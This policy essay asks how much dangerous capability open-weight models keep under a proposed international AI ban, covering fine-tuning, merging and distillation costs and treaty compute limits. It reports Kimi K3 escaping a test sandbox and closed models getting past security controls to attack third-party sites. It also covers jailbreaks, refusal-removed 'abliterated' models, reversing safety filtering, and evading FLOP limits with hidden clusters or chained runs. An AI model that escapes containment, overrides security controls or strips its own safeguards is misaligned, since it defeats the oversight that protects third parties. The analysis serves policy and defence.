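An index score doesn't show which tasks a model is good enough to do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1. That is surely an exaggeration, given how much people used R1 on OpenRouter, but becoming good enough to be useful can matter more than gaining several points on an index. If a ban began today, companies and criminals could both keep a good deal of the commercial benefit of AI by using these models.

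### Harm and incidents

The best-documented recent case of attackers using an open-weight developer's model is an espionage campaign by a China-linked group. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the group used an AI attack tool with a DeepSeek model and a second commercial model. The campaign began on October 17 and reached at least 14 countries in 11 days. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, it targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence organisations.

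iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers worked inside the systems of nine organisations. Most of the 200 targets may therefore have kept them out. A person directed the models throughout, and a Google threat researcher told iTnews that there is no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. CrowdStrike is mainly concerned that tools like this let a small team attack many targets at once.

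What the case implies for a ban depends on whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used its online service, which is unclear. If the group used the service, DeepSeek could have closed its accounts. The group might then have switched to downloaded weights, but at that scale it would have needed a lot of hardware. A single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to iTnews. At the cautious rate for 16 H100s, processing that many would take nearly five days, or less if the software can reuse text it has already processed. An undeclared cluster might manage a few such intrusions in 11 days, but probably not attacks on 200 organisations. The attack tool was open-source, and its developer withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating.

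In August, the American research group Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software. Some later accounts give the impression that the escape happened at AISI, but Frontier ran the test independently, using AISI's free sandbox software (Insurance Journal, 2026). K3 did not try to attack other companies' websites, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both reported over the summer that their closed models had got past security controls and attacked third-party sites. The escape therefore isn't evidence that open models are more prone to this behaviour, though only the developers of closed models can withdraw them afterwards.

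Testers have found that the models themselves put few obstacles in the way of misuse. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards, although it refused most openly malicious requests. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi K2.6, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The model then produced text about terrorist plots, chemical weapons and bioweapons, though this does not prove that the instructions would work. A search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse, returns more than 8,000 models.

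Few cases of harm from open-weight models are publicly known, but that doesn't show that harm is rare. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned their accounts. It could do this because it runs the model and can see how customers use it. When someone runs a model on a private machine, nobody else can see how they use it. The known cases therefore come mostly from victims and security companies, who are much more likely to notice a cyberattack than someone preparing a weapon.

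Defenders benefit from open weights too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack, CBS News reported. A ban that removed released models from legitimate companies but not from criminals would make this kind of work harder. AISI sees open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. That time helps only if the fixes reach users, and Epoch's Firefox test shows how an attacker could exploit a weakness before they do.

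### Developers are holding back some releases

Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open models, became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, after their government drafted export controls on AI tools that can attack critical systems. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without the weights. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, but first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

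Alibaba's decision continues a practice of more than a year, in which it has published many models but kept some of its strongest ones closed. The table accompanying Epoch AI's estimate of the lag lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through Alibaba's own service. Meta, which built its reputation in open AI on Llama, has moved the same way, releasing Muse Spark without weights in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 points, higher than any open model in that part of Epoch's data.

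If more companies keep their best models closed, the lag should grow. If they instead reduce only the offensive hacking skill of the models they release, the floor for that skill could stay near the level of K3 and GLM-5.3 while the general floor keeps rising with the trend. How well this works will depend on how much of the skill they remove, which outside testers can check, and on how easily someone can restore it with further training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of the training data is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

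Caution by some developers has a limited effect, because the capability floor depends on the best model anyone has published. The floor can't fall when one company weakens its next release, and it rises when any competitor publishes a model stronger than the current best. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains came from post-training. If so, a company could raise the floor by improving a model that is already public, without paying for another pre-training run.

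## What fine-tuning adds to a released model

Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, but it is an AI company with experienced staff and plenty of chips. How far the capability floor could rise under a ban depends partly on what people with far fewer resources could do with weights they already have. Changing how a model behaves takes very few resources. Making a model much more capable has taken far more, although reinforcement learning may need less computation than MIRI assumed when setting the limits in its draft agreement.

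### Ways to change released weights

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. For example, someone who wants a model to answer tax questions collects a few thousand questions with good answers, and a training program shifts every weight slightly to make those answers more likely. The main obstacle is memory. For each weight, the program also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight with common software. A 70-billion-weight model needs about 1,120 GB, just under the 1,280 GB that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need almost 11,000 GB.

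Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory because it leaves the original weights alone. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix *W* that the user wants to adjust, LoRA adds two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, and trains only those. The model then computes with

*W* + *AB*

where the product *AB* has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1 percent as many. The number 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The program still has to run every example through the whole model, so LoRA saves at most about a third of the arithmetic. But the frozen weights can stay in a quantised format, so DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per weight, plus its LoRA matrices, would fit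 on 16 H100s.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check the model's answers, but it doesn't need example answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program marks each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers have used it to produce most of the recent gains in reasoning and in long tasks that involve tools.

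### What a run costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Running the model forwards over a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, as in inference. Working backwards to find the correction for each weight takes about four more. Training a dense 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens (roughly 750 books) therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

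The table compares this with other runs. The times are based on the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s. The costs are scaled down from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which puts the price of 10^24 FLOP at around a million dollars.

| Model | Training text | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
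| Qwen3 14B | 100 million tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes | $9 |
| Dense 70-billion-weight model | 100 million tokens | 4 × 10^19 | 44 minutes | $40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 billion tokens | 10^22 | 7.3 days | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 450 billion tokens | 10^23 | 73 days | $100,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 takes little compute per token for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its weights at a time. Even the compute in the last row is only about 3 percent of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train the model.

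People can do the smallest of these runs at home. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the Qwen3 run would take about 8 to 25 hours on a PC, with LoRA to save memory. The costs in the table exclude labor and data, which can easily cost more than the computing.

### How much ability further training has added

The clearest evidence on how gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000. The results fitted a curve that flattens out:

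gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (*C*½ ÷ *C*)^*k*)

Here *C* is the computing power spent so far, *C*½ is the amount that produces half the maximum gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If *k* is 1, spending ten times *C*½ yields 91 percent of the maximum gain and a hundred times yields 99 percent, so extra computing power eventually adds almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues used the earlier part of their longest run to predict the later part, and the prediction was close.

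The maximum depends on the method, however. Switching the model's last layer to a more precise number format raised the estimated maximum success rate from 52 to 61 percent. A change like this takes a few lines of code and could spread to every copy of a model. A limit on FLOP wouldn't stop it, so the draft's limits on research matter as much here as its limits on computing power.

The result also depends on the size of the starting model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones generally did better after the same amount of computation. Early in training, though, the 32-billion-weight model outperformed the 72-billion one, because the same computation allowed it more training steps. Someone with a small hidden cluster might therefore do better starting with a medium-sized model than with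 the largest one.

In the best-known run of this kind, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to make R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 and one of the first open models that could reason at length. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or 3.75 percent of the computing power used in pre-training. Repeating it would be slow but possible. It would take about 260 days on 16 chips or about 42 days on 100, and longer if done less efficiently than DeepSeek did it.

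The American company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has trained another company's open weights much further. It built its coding model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, first continuing the pre-training on text with a lot of code and then applying reinforcement learning. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's error in continued pre-training also improved the results of reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 61.7, up from 47.9 for its predecessor, Composer 1.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

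These figures don't show how much Cursor added to K2.5, because the change in score from the predecessor may reflect a better starting model as well as more training. The successor, Composer 2.5, also began from K2.5's weights and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So further training can take an open model close to the frontier in a commercially important skill.

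But Cursor's project was large. A Cursor employee said publicly that only about a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model, which means Cursor did roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot. If we assume that K2.5 took as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 90 times the draft's limit on post-training, and 16 H100s would need about 18 years to do it.

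### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. At MIRI's prices, a million dollars buys 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's post-training limit. They don't report how much computation they used.

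They trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

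Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition challenges, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Like o3, it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained the released model extensively to avoid these. More attempts raised its score only slowly, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

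OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached its "High" level of risk. This conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, although it published results for the modified versions as well as the original. Wallace and colleagues also list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and more pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had left out might have helped.

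The study suggests that further training adds less to a model whose developer has already done a lot of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 had much more to gain than gpt-oss because DeepSeek released it before doing the large run that produced R1-Zero. Most leading open models of 2026 have, like gpt-oss, already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so modest runs after a ban would probably add less to them than DeepSeek added to V3. This inference calls for some caution, because if Z.ai is right about where GLM-5.3's gains came from, GLM-5.2 had a good deal left to gain despite being the strongest open model of its time.

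### How well the post-training limit would hold

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only the MIRI draft sets a strict limit on post-training, at 10^23 FLOP. That limit would clearly ban a project as large as Cursor's, but it is much less clear that it would ban another R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's chips had done as much arithmetic per hour in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as in pre-training, the run would have taken about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, barely over the limit.

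The real figure was probably lower, because chips spend much of a reinforcement learning run waiting for the model to generate its attempts one token at a time. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues suggests how much lower. In their standard setup, each training step used 768 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens. Counting two FLOP per weight for generating each token and six for training on it, 7,400 steps on an 8-billion-weight model take at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^22 with the largest batches they tested, which were 2.5 times as large. By comparison, 100,000 H100-hours at the speed MIRI assumes would produce 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chips in the study were faster than H100s.

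On this estimate, a run that used 100,000 chip-hours would only just cross the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The estimate is rough, but a modest error would not close the gap. The FLOP limits are therefore much looser for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training. But a small hidden cluster would also take far longer than 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP with reinforcement learning, so the shortage of chips would hold people back more than the legal limit. A rule for reinforcement learning might work better if it counted chip-hours as well as FLOP.

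Because the limit applies to each run separately, a cluster of 16 H100s could complete five runs of just under 10^23 FLOP in a year, each starting from the previous run's weights. In two years the model would have received about 10^24 FLOP of extra training, as much as the draft allows for a new model. Each run would need approval because it is above the reporting line, but someone with a hidden cluster would not ask for it. The wording matters more for an honest company. MIRI explains that people may keep using old models, "including post-training these models up to the Strict Post-training threshold". This sounds like a single allowance per model, so the drafters may have meant the limit to cover all the runs combined.

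*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, uses a stricter way of counting. It adds the computation used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the computation used to train the original model. Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, people could still fine-tune every model discussed here. But counting this way under MIRI's much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would ban all fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, even a run costing a few dollars, because the original training already exceeds that ceiling.

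Drafters could instead count only the training that a model receives after the treaty takes effect and limit the total to 10^23 FLOP. A monitored data centre could record this training, but the weights themselves contain no reliable record of it, so someone could download a fine-tuned model from a stranger without knowing how much of the allowance its makers had used. The rule would therefore constrain companies that use declared facilities and have to account for where their models came from, but restraining people who train in secret would depend mostly on the limits on chips and on sharing better methods.

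### What developers can fix before release

Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so developers have looked for protections that are harder to remove. The most promising is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Fine-tuning can easily change whether a model uses what it knows, but teaching it a subject it has never seen takes more work.

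For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents that contained words from a list of terms related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents. They tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on general tests.

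O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect would last by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly weakened the other safeguards.

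By the rule of thumb, the attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI draft. It ran for 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount" and that someone able to do it could easily run it for longer. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Their research set of 24,453 documents came from a project that cost more than 200,000 dollars. A real attacker would need text that is more dangerous and harder to find, but a government with its own specialists might already have it.

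The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage containing the missing knowledge. Adding a safeguard after pre-training reduced this problem, but no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues did not test hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming and would probably be much harder to filter out without making the model worse at other tasks.

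Lightly filtering pre-training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without this filtering, and the two did about equally well on biology when neither refused. Researchers have also had some success in restoring missing knowledge to biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on those genomes later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

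Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. They found that a developer could later teach the missing content back to a model fairly efficiently, but that an outside attacker would need a lot of compute to do so. Filtering also had a stronger effect on larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion weights, and the largest open models are more than a thousand times bigger.

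In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained the model to be bad at a subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless example. After filtering medical documents out of the pre-training data, they interrupted training every 50 steps to push the weights in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as a model pre-trained on unfiltered data did.

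| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with size. The largest model lost little general ability, although it got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The attack still takes little computation, however. Training a model with a billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in about 13 seconds at the speed MIRI assumes. In all four models, the attack needed 0.01 to 0.02 percent as many tokens as pre-training. If 0.01 percent also held for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which is a large extrapolation,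 reversing the suppression would take 16 H100s about five hours.

These results look much weaker than those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the two teams measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it learns enough facts to answer hard questions, and Glarou and Jaggi found that their suppressed models recovered more slowly on medical question sets than on papers. The experiments are too different to show how long a protection would last in a large model facing a persistent attacker.

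However well filtering works, it can protect only models that developers have not yet pre-trained, so it does nothing about K3, GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded. It could still limit how much later releases raise the minimum level of a particular danger, provided that all the leading open-weight developers did it and attackers couldn't get the missing knowledge by running an older, unfiltered model alongside the new one.

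## What merging, distillation and added tools contribute

Fine-tuning takes chips, examples and some skill, even when the computing costs only a few dollars. People can also get more from released models with little or no training. They can merge several fine-tuned versions into one, use a released model to teach another, or give a model better prompts, more tools and more time to reason. Most of these methods take so little computation that the FLOP limits in the MIRI draft agreement would not stop them, so their effect on the floor depends on how much ability they add.

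### How merging works

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights:

*W* = *a* × *W*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *W*₂

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of the two models, and *a* is the share given to *W*₁, often one half. Task arithmetic starts instead from the base model that both came from, with weights *W*₀. It subtracts the base from each fine-tuned copy to find what the fine-tuning changed, then adds the changes to the base:

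*W* = *W*₀ + λ × [(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₀)]

The number λ sets how strongly the changes apply. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a copy fine-tuned on mathematics and 0.47 in a copy fine-tuned on programming. The average of the two copies is 0.515. Task arithmetic adds the changes of +0.06 and −0.03 to the base weight, which gives 0.53 if λ is 1. If λ is one half, the result is the same as the average. The two changes partly cancel, and the main weakness of merging is that what one copy learned can undo what another learned.

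Both formulas pair up weights by position, so the models need the same architecture, which rules out averaging Kimi K3 with GLM-5.3. The models usually need a common ancestor too. Two models trained separately may both be good at arithmetic but use weights in different positions to do it, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, describe this as a landscape in which height stands for error. Copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to lie in the same basin, so the point halfway between them is also low. Models in separate basins may have a ridge between them, in which case their average has a higher error.

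People who merge public models therefore mostly work with derivatives of a single release. Small Qwen models have many derivatives, but the largest models have far fewer because few people can afford to fine-tune them.

### What merged models gain

Wortsman and colleagues, who worked mainly with image classifiers, fine-tuned one model 72 times with different settings. The best single version correctly classified 80.38 percent of the test images, and the average of all 72 did slightly worse, at 79.97 percent. When they added versions one at a time and kept only those that didn't lower accuracy on a separate set of images, the merged model reached 81.03 percent. With a much larger model, the same procedure raised accuracy from 90.78 to 90.94 percent, a record at the time. The gains were small, but the merged model took no more computation to run than any one of the versions it combined.

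Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that the weight changes made by fine-tuning can be subtracted from a model as well as added to it. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. They also tested the changes from 427 compatible models that other people had shared on Hugging Face and added the most useful ones to a text classifier. Its average accuracy on four tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6 percent.

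The Japanese company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to find good ways to merge models. The program tries many merges, keeps those that score best on a test, and varies them to produce the next round. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024, published in a journal in 2025) applied this method to a Japanese language model and two mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights. The best merged model of the same size averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese-language tests, compared with about 66 for its best parent and about 71.5 for a model with ten times as many weights. The program could also rearrange or repeat the parents' layers, but that alone scored much worse, at 53.2.

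Searching for merging recipes has since become easier. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a free software library for evolutionary merging and a search method that finds comparable recipes with far fewer trials.

Most merges of public models gain less than Sakana's. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found that merged models generally perform somewhere between their parents. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata ran the test most relevant to a ban in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), because they used models people had already published. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they took 12 fine-tuned versions from the internet, merged them with six methods and ran 16 standard benchmarks.

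Only plain task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Merging all 12 versions raised average accuracy above the base model's by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. Two other, more elaborate methods made the models worse, one by more than 5 points on average. Both also moved the weights much further from the base, which fits the idea of a basin.

Hitit and colleagues conclude that the merged model usually also beats its best parent, in three of the four families. This claim is doubtful because, in their published results, three quarters of the single Qwen3 4B versions score higher than the one listed as best, which cannot be right. The comparison with the base model doesn't have this problem.

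Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, found larger gains and a serious weakness. They trained five specialists from each of three base models, one each in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use, then merged each set. The table shows some results for Qwen3 8B. DELLA is a form of task arithmetic that drops many of the smaller changes. MOPD is a form of distillation in which each specialist teaches its own subject.

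| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v5) | Tool use (BFCL v3) | Average of eight tests, relative to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist in each subject | 67.9 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 68.1 | 56.6 | 31.5 | 0.96 |
| DELLA | 69.4 | 59.7 | 37.8 | 0.99 |
| MOPD | 59.8 | 45.9 | 66.9 | 0.96 |

Both merged models were clearly better at programming than the programming specialist, probably because the training in mathematics and science helped. But they lost most of their skill with tools. Specialists that had never trained on tools scored 28 to 30 on the same test, so task arithmetic kept almost nothing of what the tool specialist had learned. This matters because attacks on computer networks, like most long tasks that models do on their own, depend on tools.

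The gains also depended on the base model. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.2 3B, every merged model did worse than the specialists on all eight benchmarks, and the best one averaged 57 percent of the specialists' scores.

People under a ban might try to improve a model by merging in each new fine-tuned version as someone publishes it. Cai and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B and five specialist models. With two of the merging methods, adding the specialists one at a time produced a model that did about 12 percent worse on average than merging all five at once. Adding the tool specialist last barely improved tool use and made the model worse at mathematics and programming.

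On this evidence, merging can combine abilities that people have already trained into copies of one model, and sometimes improve on them a little. It hasn't produced a model much more capable than the models that went into it, so it would probably raise the floor much less than the fine-tuning that creates those models.

### Distillation from a released model

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, here a released model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes it as a popular way to make capable models without the huge cost of training from scratch. The two models can have different architectures, so K3 could be distilled into a model it could not be merged with.

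In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on the text. A student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a 70 percent chance and another 30 percent, a text shows only the word it picked, while the probabilities show that both were reasonable. For each position in the text, training then reduces

error = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

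where *p* is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The error is zero when the two agree. Companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal only the text, or a few of the probabilities. Anyone with a model's weights can see all of them, so an open model can teach in ways that a closed one normally can't.

Teaching a small model this way takes little compute. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), which used a family of Qwen models, generating the teacher's answers took about 50 hours on one H100, training the student on them took 9.8 hours, and a final stage, in which the student writes and the teacher supplies the probabilities, took 196.8 hours. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, the three stages together use at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which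 monitoring would start under their draft. Sixteen H100s could do the work in about 16 hours.

The draft would count even less than that, because its limits apply to training and the teacher only runs inference. Suppose someone has DeepSeek-R1 write a billion tokens of worked solutions and trains Qwen3 14B on them. By the rules of thumb, R1 uses about 7 × 10^19 FLOP to write the text and the student uses about 9 × 10^19 to learn from it, so nearly half of the computation would fall outside the cap. The 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, wouldn't count either. A cap on the student's own training is therefore a poor guide to how capable the student can become. Aguirre's way of counting would cover the teacher's writing, because it includes the preparation of fine-tuning data.

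Chips still limit how much training text someone can generate with a released model. At the cautious rate for an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, R1 would need three or four days to generate a billion tokens. Using the draft's full allowance of 10^24 FLOP to train a model the size of Qwen3 14B would take about 11 trillion tokens, which the same cluster would need about a hundred years to generate, or ten at the most optimistic rate. A hidden group could therefore use a released model to post-train another one, but it would have to find most of its pre-training text elsewhere. A declared data centre could generate far more, but only with the inspectors' approval.

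A student model usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher. Cai and colleagues found that distillation kept tool use almost intact, whereas merging lost it, but the students fell well short of the specialist mathematics models. Distillation is therefore more useful for running existing abilities on cheaper hardware than for raising the highest level of ability available. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 are the best-known example.

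Distillation could also make the best open models more capable, if the teacher is a closed model. The MIRI draft allows companies to keep running their existing services, including models that were more capable than any open model when the ban began. Customers could collect answers from those models and use them to post-train an open model, in runs too small to need approval. The lag between open and closed models would then shrink during the ban, at least in skills where the closed services answer freely. Some companies already look for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, but under a ban they might have less commercial reason to do so.

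Old released models could also undermine the protection that developers get from filtering dangerous material out of pre-training data. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models*, a teacher model that can recite its training data will expose its students to that data. An unfiltered model could likewise supply some of the text that was removed from a newer model's training data. How much is uncertain, since a model that knows a subject only roughly would make a poor teacher of it.

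Developers may be able to make a model hard to distill. *Distillation Traps and Guards* describes a treatment that takes 141.5 H100-hours and makes student models learn poorly from the treated model's outputs. It is meant to protect a developer's intellectual property, and it could work well for a closed model. But anyone with the weights of an open model could probably train the effect away, as they can with other safeguards. The models already released haven't had this treatment.

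### Tools, prompts and longer reasoning

A model can also do better without any change to its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed five kinds of methods: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, programs that guide a model through a task in steps (scaffolding), choosing the best of several answers, and generating new training data. Only some of these involve further training. To compare them, they estimated how much more training computation would give the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than five times the original training computation, and some to more than twenty times.

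Taking a fivefold gain literally would overstate the effect. DeepSeek-V3 would then perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the draft's ceiling for new models. But each method helps with only some tasks, so the gains are specific to particular benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues took them from published results without running experiments. The figures are from 2023. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools before release, so a model like K3 already has much of this benefit, and the measured floor includes it. The way people run an open model still matters. For instance, GLM-5.2 did worse in CAISI's mathematics tests until the testers used Z.ai's prompt.

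Repeated attempts show both the promise and the limits of this approach. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would have a 65 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, and a 90 percent chance in 22. In practice, a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time, which may be why OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss improved so slowly with more attempts. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, for example by testing whether code runs.

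OpenAI estimated 367 attempts per challenge for that model. If each attempt used a million tokens, 16 H100s running at the cautious rate for R1 could make that many in a little over a day. The hobbyist's server that runs K3 from slow memory would need almost four years. Run-time methods therefore add the most capability for people with many chips. A limit on unmonitored hardware would restrict these methods, even though a limit on training doesn't.

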